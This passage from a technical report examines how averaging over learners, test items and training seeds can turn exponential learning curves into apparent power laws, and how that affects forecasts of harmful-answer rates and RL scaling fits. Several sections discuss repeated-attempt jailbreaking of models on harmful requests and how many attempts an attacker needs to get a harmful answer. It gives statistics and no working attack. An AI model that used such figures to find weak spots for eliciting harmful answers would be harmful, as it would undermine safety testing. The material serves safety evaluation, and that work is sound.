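Averaging over learners doesn't always change which functional form fits best. Anderson and Tweney (1997) tested this on forgetting curves, where the mathematics is the same. In an extreme example, they averaged two exponentials, one losing 5% at each step and the other 95%. A power law explained 93% of the variance in the average, and an exponential explained 84%. But when they averaged two similar exponentials, an exponential still fitted slightly better than a power law.

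They then simulated 100 experiments, each with 20 people whose forgetting rates varied randomly around 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The power law fitted the average better in only 5% of the experiments. In Murre and Chessa's simulations, however, the power law fitted better as soon as the group had more than a few learners. The results probably differ because Murre and Chessa's rates were more spread out. In their main example, the standard deviation equaled the mean rate rather than half of it.

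The table gives the average harmful-answer rate, calculated with the gamma formula, for three populations of models that all start at 40% and have the same mean learning rate.

| Safety examples | All rates equal | Standard deviation half the mean | Standard deviation equal to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 14.7% | 16.4% | 20% |
| 3,000 | 2.0% | 4.3% | 10% |
| 7,000 | 0.04% | 0.70% | 5% |

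With the moderate spread, the average is close to the exponential after 1,000 examples but about 19 times as high after 7,000. An exponential with a floor of zero, drawn through that population's first two values, predicts 0.08% at 7,000 examples, about a ninth of the true value. An extrapolation can therefore be badly wrong even when the distortion is too small to notice in the data used for the fit.

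Anderson and Tweney found that noise near zero can also produce spurious power laws. They added random noise to each simulated person's scores and discarded any negative values. At the highest noise level, the power law fitted better than the exponential in 97% of 200 experiments. When they allowed negative scores, few spurious power laws appeared, so the effect came from the floor at zero, not from noise alone. However, their exponential had no asymptote, and adding one could have accounted for some of the curves' flattening.

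The averaging objection also doesn't rule out the power law in every case. Supporters of a power law of forgetting replied that their conclusion held under a different averaging method, and that the power law fitted individual subjects' data much better.

### Geometric means and smoothing

That reply used the geometric mean instead of the arithmetic mean. For two learners, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their scores. This fully solves the problem for exponentials that fall to zero, because the geometric mean of e^(−r₁x) and e^(−r₂x) is an exponential whose rate is the average of r₁ and r₂.

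*Averaging Learning Curves Across and Within Participants* (Brown and Heathcote, 2003) shows that taking the geometric mean doesn't solve the problem in general. One difficulty arises when failure rates level off above zero. Suppose two learners start at a failure rate of 40% and share a floor of 10%, and one closes half of the remaining gap per unit of training while the other closes nine-tenths. The gap between their geometric mean and the floor shrinks to 27% of its previous size over the first unit, 43% over the second and 51% over the third. If the geometric mean followed an exponential, that percentage would stay the same. The geometric mean is also useless once any learner reaches a failure rate of zero, because the average is then zero.

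According to Brown and Heathcote, smoothing within one learner does much less harm than averaging over learners. The average of e^(−γx) over a block of length w is its value at the start of the block multiplied by (1 − e^(−γw)) / (γw), and this factor is the same for every block. Smoothing an exponential therefore changes the height of the gap but not its rate or form. Smoothing changes a power law slightly, mostly early on, when a block covers a large part of the training so far.

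This reassurance applies to smooth curves. A moving average over 100 trials turns a sudden jump into a ramp 100 trials long. *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation* likewise finds systematic errors when performance changes inside the window.

### Slow starts and sudden steps

The exponential law of practice needed a correction too. Like the power law, it implies that improvement is fastest at the very start, but some learners start slowly. Evans and colleagues added a delay, τ, to both forms. In the delayed exponential, the share of the initial gap that remains after N trials is

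gap = (τ + 1) / (τ + e^(rN))

With τ = 0, this is the ordinary exponential. Written as a growth equation for the fraction learned, L, it becomes

dL/dN = r(1 − L)(1 + τL) / (1 + τ)

A larger delay moves the curve from the exponential equation towards the logistic one. The curve is S-shaped if τ is above 1, but its tail remains exponential.

Evans and colleagues fitted delayed and ordinary versions of the exponential and the power law to data from 17 of the experiments that Heathcote and colleagues had used. They estimated separate parameters for each person and condition, treated different test items as different conditions, and compared the forms by their estimated accuracy on new data. The delayed exponential was the most accurate in 11 data sets, the ordinary exponential in four, and the delayed power law in two, both on mental arithmetic. The ordinary power law was the most accurate in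 none. Adding a constant to N, to allow for practice before the experiment, still left it less accurate than the delayed power law in every data set.

Perceptual learning gives a similar result with a different measure. In *Assessing the functions underlying learning using by-trial and by-participant models*, Cochrane and Green (2021) trained people to spot an odd patch of texture or to judge the direction of moving dots. On the texture task, the ordinary exponential fit best for about nine in ten people. On the dot task, a Weibull function, which extends the exponential to allow a slow start, fit best for most people. When they averaged over people, the exponential still fit the texture data best, but a power law fit the dot data best.

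However, they had excluded 50 of their 132 participants for failing to learn, so these results describe only people who improved. Their method also often failed to recover the right form from simulated data for a single learner. Averaging hides individual differences, but a single person's data may be too noisy to identify a form. Estes and Maddox (2005), in *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits*, therefore treat the choice between averaged and individual data as a trade-off between risks.

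Some individual curves aren't smooth. In alphabet arithmetic, a learner checks whether F + 9 = O by counting nine letters on from F, and may later remember the answer instead. Evans and colleagues found sharp transitions in 71% of the practice series from one such experiment. The delayed exponential was the best of the four forms there too, but it fitted badly when a learner had switched to remembering and then occasionally went back to counting. Tim Rickard, whose data these were, has since compared the delayed exponential with an account in which people first calculate at a constant speed and then retrieve answers from memory, and only the retrieval follows a power law.

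Steps are common in other tasks. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* describes four tasks in which the power law fitted the group averages well, but a smooth curve best described only 14% to 22% of the participants. The best-fitting curves for the rest included steps. Curves with steps are more flexible than smooth ones, so some may have fitted best because they captured noise.

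Individual learning curves that are sudden steps can average to either an exponential or a power law. If every learner has the same constant chance per trial of suddenly mastering the task, the group average is exactly exponential. If learners instead master the task at different rates r, distributed with density e^(−r), the average is 1 / (1 + x), where x is the amount of practice. So a good exponential fit to a group average doesn't prove that individuals learn exponentially.

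Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, argue that averaging over animals and over whole sessions has made animal learning look slower than it is. They suggest aligning the animals' curves at the point where each reaches a set level of performance, instead of at the start of training. This keeps a sudden improvement visible if the animals share one, but it can also exaggerate the improvement, because a noisy curve tends to first reach that level during a lucky stretch.

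### What carries over to language models

The algebra applies to any group whose members improve at different rates. The "learners" can be separate training runs or, within one model, separate harmful requests. A model's harmful-answer rate is an average over requests, so it could follow a power law even if the failure rate on each request fell exponentially.

The findings about people carry over to training runs much less well. Participants bring different abilities, strategies and earlier practice to an experiment. Training runs that differ only in their seed start from the same model and see similar data, so their rates of improvement may vary far less. An exponential law for key presses or moving dots also gives little reason to expect one for refusals.

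Developers also have less need to average over learners. A person's practice trials are usually also the test trials, so each point on that person's curve is a single noisy response time. A developer can save a copy of the model at any stage of training and test it on thousands of prompts without changing it, so even one run can produce a precise curve.

Noise near zero can still bias the curve, but in a different way. A measured harmful-answer rate can't be negative, but its average over many tests is still close to the true rate. Discarding the tests that find no harmful answers, for example because a logarithmic plot can't show zeros, biases that average upward. With a true rate of 0.5% and 200 prompts per test, about 37% of tests find no harmful answers. The remaining tests average 0.79%, so the end of the curve looks flatter than it is.

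## Language-model test data: averaging over items and seeds

The clearest evidence that averaging over test items can turn exponentials into a power law comes from experiments on models that have finished training. Researchers give a model the same item thousands of times and record how many attempts it takes to get one success. The horizontal axis is the number of attempts, not the amount of training, so these results apply to training only by analogy.

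### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves an item with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability that the item is still unsolved after k attempts is (1 − p)^k, so the curve for a single item is exponential. With p = 10%, that probability is 35% after 10 attempts and 0.003% after 100.

Averages over whole benchmarks fall much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using other researchers' data. In one data set, small open language models from the Pythia family made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. In the other, testers tried repeatedly to make seven models comply with 159 harmful requests.

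The measure was the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is close to the average failure rate when failures are rare. For all the Pythia models, it fell as a power of the number of attempts, k, with an exponent of 0.194 for the smallest model and 0.370 for the largest. Halving the measure therefore takes about 36 times as many attempts with the smallest model and 6.5 times as many with the largest. On the harmful requests, the measure followed a power law for six of the seven models, with exponents between 0.256 and 0.492.

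Schaeffer and colleagues also plotted every item separately and found exponential curves. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they estimated each curve with a formula that uses only the total numbers of attempts and successes, which gives a nearly exponential curve whatever order the successes came in. This hardly matters for the mathematics problems, where the attempts were independent and so the curves should be exponential anyway. For the harmful requests, the testers worked in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that "independent" is not fully correct there. The more informative finding is how p varies between items.

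### The items that almost never succeed

If f(p) is the density of success probabilities across items, the average failure rate after k attempts is

average failure = ∫ (1 − p)^k · f(p) dp

with the integral running from 0 to 1. As with fast and slow learners, nearly all the failures that remain when k is large come from the slow items, here those with p below about 1/k. Suppose that f(p) is close to C · p^(b−1) near zero. The share of items with p below 1/k is then (C/b) · k^(−b), which shrinks as a power of k. The full calculation replaces (1 − p)^k with e^(−kp) and gives

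average failure ≈ C · Γ(b) · k^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant for any given b.

If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, b = 1 and the average failure rate after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1), which is about 9% after 10 attempts and 1% after 100. If b is below 1, as in all the fits above, the density of p keeps rising as p approaches zero, and many items are therefore close to impossible.

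Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse. If the average follows a power law with exponent b, the density of success probabilities p near zero must behave like p^(b−1), provided that the density is continuous there without wild oscillations and that no group of items has a success probability of exactly zero. The last condition matters in practice because if 3% of items were impossible, the average failure rate would level off at 3%.

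Llama 3 8B Instruct was an exception to this pattern. The testers succeeded on every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no tail of near-impossible items, and their average failure rate fell faster than any power law. A slow power law was the safer result in these tests, because the tail consisted of requests that a model almost never complied with. In safety training it is the less safe result, because the slow items are the requests that the model keeps answering.

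The source of such tails is less clear. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that designers deliberately give benchmarks a wide spread of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to notice and report a power law than an untidy curve. If so, the exponent depends on the benchmark as much as on the model. If a designer dropped every item with a success rate below 1%, the same model's average would have an exponential tail.

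The average curve alone also can't establish the cause. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) had already derived the power law from items of varying difficulty, but it also tried assuming instead that all items are equally hard and the attempts are correlated. In that version, the i-th attempt counts as only 1/i^κ of an independent one. With κ = 1 and a 30% chance of success on the first attempt, the failure rate on every item after k attempts falls roughly as k^(−0.36), which is also a power law. Levi found that both versions described the published averages well, at least for large numbers of attempts.

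When the exponent is below 1, the average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen item is infinite, because a few very hard items take up most of the attempts (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026, *More Bang for the Buck*). In the paper's example, a model has 120 attempts for eight coding problems and works on each until it is solved. It gets stuck on the third and never reaches the other five.

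### Estimating the tail

Such a tail is hard to measure because attempts on the important items hardly ever succeed. With 1,000 attempts per item, items with p = 0.01% and p = 0.001% will both usually show no successes. The usual method avoids this problem by fitting a straight line to the average across items on log-log axes.

Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the items' success rates and calculate the average curve from it. Items with no successes still count, because the fitted distribution must put about the right share of items below the smallest measurable rate. On synthetic data with a known exponent, the relative error in the exponent was about a tenth of the straight-line method's, and the new method needed 100 to 10,000 times less sampling for the same accuracy. The real data had no known exponent to compare with. The two methods agreed closely on the mathematics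 problems when they used all the samples, and less closely on the harmful requests.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on the earlier paper, showed in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the earlier estimator's binning of items puts too much weight near zero, so it underestimates success after many attempts. Their replacement fits a beta distribution directly to each item's counts of attempts and successes. They also make more attempts on the items with the fewest successes so far, because the curve at large k depends almost entirely on items with p near zero.

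Kazdan and colleagues gave each method at most 10,000 attempts for a whole benchmark and compared its forecasts with results from 10,000 attempts on every item. The new method came closest across the models and benchmarks they tried, which included harmful requests. The straight-line method did particularly badly and often predicted success rates above 100%. On the real data, they found it hard to separate the benefit of the better fit from that of the better sampling. They also couldn't check success rates below about 1 in 10,000, which is a serious limit for a model that answers billions of requests.

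### Would training show the same effect?

If repeated attempts at an item are independent, that item's curve must be exponential. An item's curve during training need not be, because a model can improve on one request by learning from another, or get worse on a request it used to refuse. In the two-answer example, plain policy gradient produced a power law on a single prompt. If the average harmful-answer rate follows a power law during safety training, the cause could be averaging over items, the learning process itself, or both.

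To find out whether averaging causes the slowdown, researchers would need to test the same items at many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and check whether each item's harmful-answer rate falls by the same fraction with every equal addition of training. If it does, but the average rate falls by a smaller fraction each time, averaging is responsible. If the fraction also shrinks for individual items, averaging is at most part of the explanation.

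Such records need many answers per item. If the model answers a request harmfully 1% of the time, a sample of 100 answers often contains no harmful ones. A sample of 1,000 typically contains 10 plus or minus 3, which is just about usable. Testing 200 requests this way at 10 checkpoints takes 2 million answers, and separating an item's difficulty from random variation between runs would require several training runs.

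The nearest published example is about mathematics. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) collected 18 post-training runs on two small base models and tested each trained model on up to 1,532 competition problems, with 64 answers per problem. The main analysis covers problems that the base model rarely solved, 156 for one base model and 249 for the other.

Different runs from the same base model tended to improve on the same problems. Duan expresses this as a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that any prediction made before training could be expected to reach with the average gain across runs. The ceiling was about 0.9 for both base models. Part of this agreement comes from using the same estimate of the base model's pass rate to calculate every gain, but the ceiling was still 0.80 and 0.84 with separate estimates. Problems therefore differ consistently across runs in how much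 they respond to training, and averaging can change a curve's shape only if such differences exist.

But Duan measured only the start and end of training, and two points can't show whether a problem's curve is exponential. A developer also can't assume that the items with the lowest starting scores improve most slowly, because the base model's pass rate correlated with later gains at only 0.19 and 0.29. The gains of a single existing checkpoint from another research group predicted a new run's gains better, with average correlations of 0.52 and 0.34. But on problems that both base models sometimes solved, the two models' gains correlated at only 0.25, so per-item records from one model may be little help in predicting another's gains.

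### Ten runs that jump

Duan's runs also differed widely from each other. The problems' response to training that was shared across runs explained 28% of the variation in a single run's gains for one base model and 36% for the other. Sampling noise explained only 5% and 7%, and the rest was specific to the run. The runs used different data and algorithms, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the seed, but seed differences alone can also make an average misleading.

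Suppose ten runs of the same safety training differ only in their seed. In each run, the model refuses 20% of harmful requests until its refusal rate suddenly jumps to 80%. The jump happens at step 100 in one run, at step 200 in another, and so on up to step 1,000. The average refusal rate then climbs from 20% to 80% by 6 percentage points every 100 steps, although no run improves gradually.

At step 500, five runs refuse 80% of harmful requests and five refuse 20%. The average is 50% with a standard error of 10 points, so an error bar of one standard error covers 40% to 60% and contains none of the ten runs. Extending a straight line through the average gives a refusal rate of 110% at step 1,500, when all ten runs refuse 80%.

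In this example, the shape of the average depends only on when the runs jump:

average = 20% + 60% × (share of runs that have jumped)

If the jumps came at steps 100, 200, 400 and so on, the average would follow the log-linear form. If most runs jumped at about the same step, the average would be S-shaped.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found real jumps of this kind in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied Pythia models during pretraining, at five sizes with ten seeds each. One task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the prompt. The probability of the correct next token stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. The timing of the jump varied between seeds, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all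 ten seeds learned it at each of the two largest sizes.

Pass/fail scoring can't explain these jumps, because the tests measured the probability of a token, which is continuous. But the checkpoints were mostly 1,000 steps apart, so a rise that took several hundred steps would also look sudden. Each test used a single prompt, and the tasks were elementary.

The same study shows how an average over items can hide jumps within one run. Baherwani and colleagues trained a small transformer on an artificial task with 16 outputs, each with its own rule. The total loss had long plateaus followed by sharp drops, which occurred when the model learned the rule for a single output. With thousands of outputs, each drop would be too small to see, and the total could look smooth.

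*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) plots results against model size or the mix of training data, not training steps, but averages mislead in the same way. The researchers trained small models on addition from hundreds of seeds and tested them on longer sums than those in the training data. At some sizes the runs split into successes and failures. As the models got larger, the most common accuracy jumped, while the mean rose more smoothly because the share of successful runs grew.

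Zhao and colleagues also made 80 versions of a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by randomly resetting its last attention layer and output layer, then trained them on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. With 5% questions in the mixture, most versions scored near 0%. With 10%, the versions split into two clusters, one near 0% and the other at or above 25%, the level of random guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around or above that level. The two clusters also appeared when they measured loss instead of accuracy.

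On a counting task, mean accuracy over seeds fell across some ranges of model size because a smaller share of runs succeeded, although the successful runs did not get worse. Similarly, a peak in an average over safety-training runs could mean that fewer runs succeeded with longer training or that every run got worse. Distinguishing between these requires looking at the individual curves.

None of these experiments shows how often jumps occur in safety training, because post-training runs usually share their starting weights. Pretraining seeds give models entirely different starting weights, and the Qwen2.5 experiment deliberately reset two layers.

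### The hardest items late in training

Averaging over items is most dangerous when the average is already low. In an invented test, a model answers each of 100 harmful requests 40% of the time before safety training. The rate halves with every 1,000 safety examples on 95 of the requests, but only with every 20,000 on the other five.

| Safety examples | Average rate | Rate on the 95 | Rate on the five | Share of harmful answers from the five |
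|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 20.9% | 20% | 38.6% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 6.6% | 5% | 36.1% | 28% |
| 5,000 | 2.9% | 1.25% | 33.6% | 59% |
| 7,000 | 1.9% | 0.31% | 31.4% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 0.04% | 28.3% | 97% |

Between 3,000 and 5,000 examples, the average more than halves, while the rate on the five slow requests hardly changes. Judging by the average after 7,000 examples, an attacker needs about 54 attempts to get a harmful answer, but one who wants an answer to one of the five slow requests needs only about three.

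A curve fitted to the average misleads here as well. An exponential through the first three rows has a floor of 1.7%, but the average is already below that at 10,000 examples and would reach 0.25% at 60,000. A developer who took the floor as the limit of this training might stop. The results for individual requests show that 95 are nearly solved, so the developer could instead write new safety examples for the other five. The developer should also read those five, because the statistics don't show whether they are dangerous or merely ambiguous.

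The simplest remedy is to plot every item and every run separately, with the average overlaid. On a logarithmic vertical axis, an item whose rate falls exponentially to zero appears as a straight line, which is shallower if the rate falls slowly, and a jump appears as a nearly vertical segment. If there are too many items for one graph, a histogram of their rates at each checkpoint shows whether a second group is separating from the rest.

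Quantiles also help if they reach far enough into the tail. In the invented test, the median and the 90th percentile are both 0.31% after 7,000 examples, but the 99th percentile is 31.4%. For runs, it similarly helps to report the worst seed, or the share of seeds that meet the target, beside the mean. The average amount of training needed to fix an item is a poor summary, because a few items can make it very large, as they did for repeated attempts. The amount of training after which 99% of items meet the target is more useful.

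The worst items need a second test, because they can look worse than they are by chance. If the model has the same true rate of 2% on all 100 requests, and a developer samples 50 answers to each, the worst-looking request will still show a rate of 8% or more about five times in six. Retesting the apparent outliers with fresh answers removes this upward bias and puts the extra sampling where Kazdan and colleagues found it most useful.

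To forecast the average, the developer can fit a distribution of learning rates across items and calculate future values from it, much as Schaeffer and colleagues do for attempts. The developer first has to check that the individual curves are exponential. The developer also has to compare the forecast with later checkpoints left out of the fit, because the slowest items determine the forecast and early data contain little information about them. In the invented test, the five slow requests supply only 9% of the harmful answers after 1,000 examples, but almost all of them after 10,000.

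## Reinforcement learning runs: sigmoid, power law or straight line

The largest study of reinforcement learning runs fits a log-sigmoid to their curves, another fits a power law, and several fit a straight line against the logarithm of training. Almost all report an excellent fit. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they plot and how much of the curve their runs cover.

### The log-sigmoid on mathematics

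In October 2025, Khatri and colleagues reported on training runs totaling more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems. They measured the average pass rate on the 1,000 held-out problems every 100 steps and fitted the log-sigmoid to these measurements.

They recommend a recipe (a training algorithm together with its settings) that they call ScaleRL. Its fitted curve has A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours. The pass rate should therefore approach 61%, and the model makes half of its total gain in the first 2,542 hours. After m times the midpoint, the model has made this share of its total gain:

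1 / (1 + m^(−B))

With B = 1.92, the share is 21% at half the midpoint, 79% at twice the midpoint and about 99% at ten times the midpoint (25,420 hours). With B = 1, the shares would be 33%, 67% and 91%.

Khatri and colleagues found it difficult to fit all three constants at once, so they tried a grid of values for A and the midpoint, found the best B for each pair, and kept the combination with the smallest squared error. They also ran ScaleRL three times to see how much the estimates vary by chance. The fitted A varied by up to 0.015, so they treat differences in A of less than 0.02 between recipes as noise. Three runs give only a rough idea of that variation. There is no such margin for B, whose error depends on the value of A.

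The asymptote, A, depends on how training is implemented as well as on the model and its data. In an earlier version of the recipe, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. A curve may therefore flatten because of a fault in the training software that the developer can fix.

### The power law on the longest run

The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours and used a larger batch, so each update drew on more answers. Khatri and colleagues fitted a log-sigmoid and a power law to part of this run and compared their asymptotes. The observed pass rate levelled off near 0.65.

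| Fitting window (GPU-hours) | Log-sigmoid asymptote | Power-law asymptote |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 to 50,000 | 0.645 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.645 | 0.74 |

An asymptote of 1.0 means the model would eventually solve every problem. The power law gave the right level only when fitted to late training alone, for example from 30,000 to 60,000 hours.

The likely reason is that the curve speeds up early on, which a power law cannot do. The log-sigmoid fitted to this run has a steepness of 1.70 and a midpoint of 10,909 hours, and it speeds up until about 4,900 hours. A power law can only approximate this with a nearly straight climb, which requires a ceiling far above the data. Starting the window at 5,000 hours removes the accelerating part, and the estimate drops from 1.0 to 0.74. By 30,000 hours the run has made 85% of its gain, and the log-sigmoid is approaching a power law.

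This is good evidence against fitting a power law to a whole run of this kind, but little evidence against fitting one to the tail, where the two forms nearly agree.

The error in an asymptote also overstates the error in a forecast for any particular date. Suppose the pass rate started at 30%, and a power law with an asymptote of 1.0 matches the log-sigmoid at 10,000 and 50,000 hours. At 100,000 hours, the power law predicts 67.5% and the log-sigmoid predicts 63.7%. That 3.8-point difference is clear on 1,000 problems with 16 answers each, but it is much smaller than the gap between the two asymptotes, 1.0 and 0.645.

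### How demanding the forecasts were

Khatri and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid properly, by fitting it to the first part of a run and then continuing the run. The later points fell close to the forecasts, but most of the learning had happened before the forecasts began. The shares in this table follow from the published parameters. Llama 4 Scout is a larger model from Meta.

| Run | Fitted up to | Share of gain made | Forecast up to | Share of gain made |
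|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 8,000 hours | 90% | 16,000 hours | 97% |
| ScaleRL with larger batch | 50,000 hours | 93% | 100,000 hours | 98% |
| ScaleRL on Llama 4 Scout | 16,000 hours | 90% | 45,000 hours | 98% |

For the 100,000-hour run, the total gain is at most 64.5 percentage points, so the forecast covered a rise of at most about 3 points. If the run started at 30%, a forecast of no improvement after 50,000 hours would have been off by only 1.6 points, a smaller error than that of the power law above. The Scout forecast is a somewhat harder test because it covers nearly three times the fitted compute and a rise of up to 6 points.

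The fits also leave out the first 1,500 hours, which is roughly one pass through the training problems for most runs. During this period the pass rate climbs quickly and almost linearly, and in less stable recipes it often stalls or departs from the later trend. Leaving these hours out made little difference to the fits. On the 100,000-hour run, a fit from zero to 50,000 hours gave the same A and B as a fit starting at 1,500 hours. A fit to the entire run gave A = 0.655 and B = 1.56, so A moved by less than the margin of 0.02.

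The search for the log-sigmoid's A only allowed values from 0.45 to 0.80, whereas the power law was evidently free to reach 1.0. A power law confined to the same range would have looked less absurd. But the limits did not produce the log-sigmoid's good result, because its fitted value of 0.645 is well inside them.

Unstable recipes are a more serious problem. One early baseline broke down after about 3,500 hours, and a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's use of GRPO did so after about 6,000. In both cases the model's answers had grown so long that many hit the length limit. Once 10% to 15% of answers were cut off, performance usually fell and did not recover without intervention. Runs with another training objective, GSPO, sometimes collapsed suddenly, and Khatri and colleagues could not find out why.

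A log-sigmoid that rises towards its asymptote cannot fall, so it could not have forecast any of these failures. Khatri and colleagues developed ScaleRL partly for its stability, and their best forecasts come from runs that stayed stable. The results show that a stable run on mathematics tends to follow a log-sigmoid, but not that stability can be predicted from early pass rates. The share of answers that hit the length limit was a better warning, so it makes sense to plot it next to the pass rate.

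### Early leaders with lower asymptotes

A developer often has to choose between two recipes before either has finished training. The fitted curves for the smaller and larger batch show how this choice can go wrong. The table assumes both start from a pass rate of 30%, and its entries are values of the fitted curves, not measurements.

| GPU-hours | Batch of 768 (A = 0.610) | Batch of 2,048 (A = 0.645) |
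|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 54.4% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 58.9% | 46.0% |
| 20,000 | 60.4% | 55.4% |
| 50,000 | 60.9% | 62.1% |
| 100,000 | 61.0% | 63.7% |

At 10,000 hours the smaller batch leads by 13 points, and a developer who stopped there would choose it. The curves cross at about 38,000 hours, after which the larger batch stays ahead. The crossing point depends on the assumed starting value, but any value between 20% and 40% puts it between roughly 30,000 and 45,000 hours. The asymptotes differ by 0.035, which is more than the 0.02 margin.

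Khatri and colleagues found the same pattern when they let the model write longer answers. Raising the limit from 14,000 to about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) slowed learning at first but raised the asymptote, A, from 0.610 to 0.645. They recommend choosing the recipe with the higher asymptote first and considering speed afterwards.

That advice is sound if the developer can estimate the asymptote early, which is the harder part. At 10,000 hours, the larger-batch run has made 46% of its gain and is close to its midpoint, where a log-sigmoid looks almost like a straight line. Khatri and colleagues checked a forecast for this run that used data up to 50,000 hours, which is already past the crossing. Comparing the fitted curves can still prevent a bad decision, but it may save much less compute than the phrase "early training" suggests.

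The steepness, B, is even less reliable. Khatri and colleagues varied the number of answers per problem from 8 to 32 while keeping the batch size fixed. They judged the resulting curves to be essentially the same, but the fitted B ranged from 1.92 to 2.44. This can happen because a curve with a slightly lower asymptote and a steeper rise has nearly the same values inside the window as one with a higher asymptote and a gentler rise. When they compare the speed of recipes with similar asymptotes, they therefore use the same A for all of them and refit B.

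Their held-out problems also come from the same collection as the training problems. Runs with smaller batches kept improving on the held-out problems after they had stopped improving on separate benchmarks, so a good forecast of the held-out curve would have been a poor forecast of performance on those benchmarks.

### A power law for failures

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fit a power law to very similar training. They used GRPO on more than 50,000 mathematics problems and trained Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Their vertical axis is the failure rate on 500 held-out problems, and their horizontal axis is either the number of calculations (FLOPs) or the number of training examples. The equation is

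failure rate = K / x^k

where K is a constant for each model size and k is the rate of learning. With k = 0.1, for example, halving the failures takes about 1,000 times as much training.

Tan and colleagues found that k increases with model size, but only slightly beyond 32 billion parameters. Fits to the smaller models predicted well how fast the 72-billion-parameter model learned, and fits to early training predicted later training. R², the share of the variation a fit accounts for, was above 0.99. The equation also fitted Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

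This seems to contradict the result from the 100,000-hour run, but Tan and colleagues did not train long enough to test whether the failure rate levels off above zero. Their equation sets the floor at zero, which implies that enough training would solve every problem. Khatri and colleagues rejected that as clearly wrong for their model. Tan and colleagues' best Qwen model solved about 59% of the held-out problems, so it still failed about 41%. A floor of 10% or 20% could be hard to detect at that failure rate.

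Their data also cannot easily separate a power law from a straight line against the logarithm of training. If the failure rate falls from 60% to 45%, the power law gives 52.0% halfway along the logarithmic axis and the straight line gives 52.5%. The noise in a 500-problem test could easily hide that half-point difference. A high R² is therefore evidence that learning slows in a regular way, but it is only weak evidence for a power law over the alternatives, and even weaker evidence for a floor of zero.

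Tan and colleagues also sorted the training problems from easy to hard, so later points on a curve reflect harder problems as well as more training. A random order might have given a different k. With the total amount of training held constant, results hardly changed when the model saw each problem up to 25 times. Within that limit, the number of examples processed matters much more than the number of different examples, and a horizontal axis labelled "data" could refer to either. At 100 times, the model began to overfit.

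### Straight lines against the logarithm of compute

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, chose the log-linear form because their runs were too short to fit any other. They trained small models on chess games, then on worked examples of chess reasoning, and finally with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Using chess let them vary the amount of pretraining without much compute. In the main analysis, they plot the share of puzzles solved in one attempt against the FLOPs used for reinforcement learning, for 36 combinations of model size (20 to 680 million parameters) and amount of pretraining.

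Shen and colleagues derive their straight line from the log-sigmoid, as its tangent at one point. They say that a good fit is not evidence of unlimited improvement. They could fit the log-sigmoid's upper asymptote only for the 20-million-parameter models, where the estimates ranged from 12% to 47% depending on pretraining. They estimate that finding it for the larger models would take about ten times as much reinforcement learning.

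If the true curve is a log-sigmoid, which is steepest at its midpoint, the slope of such a line depends on where the window falls. On the easiest puzzles, the larger, better-pretrained models had low slopes because they had almost nothing left to learn. Treating the slope as a measure of learning speed would have suggested that the strongest models learned most slowly. Shen and colleagues therefore based their main results on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, where models with more pretraining improved faster. A 1-billion-parameter language model that they trained on mathematics also improved faster with more pretraining.

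How accurate their forecasts look also depends on the measure. They predicted each run's curve from its model size and pretraining, using the other 35 runs. The typical error was only 1.9 percentage points, but the median R² within a run was −0.86, so in a typical run a flat line at the run's own average would have fit better. Many runs hardly improved, so even a small error was larger than the change being forecast. A forecast can therefore predict the level of a score accurately and still be useless for deciding whether to continue training.

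Cheng and colleagues cite Meta's April 2026 announcement of its Muse Spark model as another log-linear result. By their account, Meta plotted scores on the training tasks against the number of reinforcement learning steps. Training scores can keep rising after held-out scores stop, so this line is weaker evidence about general ability than a held-out curve would be. Plotting against steps rather than GPU-hours may matter less. In two runs by Cheng and colleagues, each step took more GPU time as the model's answers grew longer, but GPU-hours still grew roughly as a power of the number of steps. When that holds, a score that is linear in the logarithm of steps is also linear in the logarithm of GPU-hours.

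### Elo ratings and win rates

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, also found straight lines, but on different axes and with agents that are not language models. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, trained the agents on two games, Starpilot and Craftax. Each point on their main curves is the best result that a search over model sizes found for a given compute budget. The curves therefore show what a developer gets from planning a larger run, not how one run improves as it continues.

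They measured performance by Elo rating, as in chess. They gave pairs of agents the same game levels, counted the higher scorer on each level as the winner, and calculated ratings from the results. Elo rose by 241 points for each tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and by 224 in Craftax. The ordinary game score was much less predictable, and in Craftax a log-linear curve did not fit it even within the range of data used to fit the curve.

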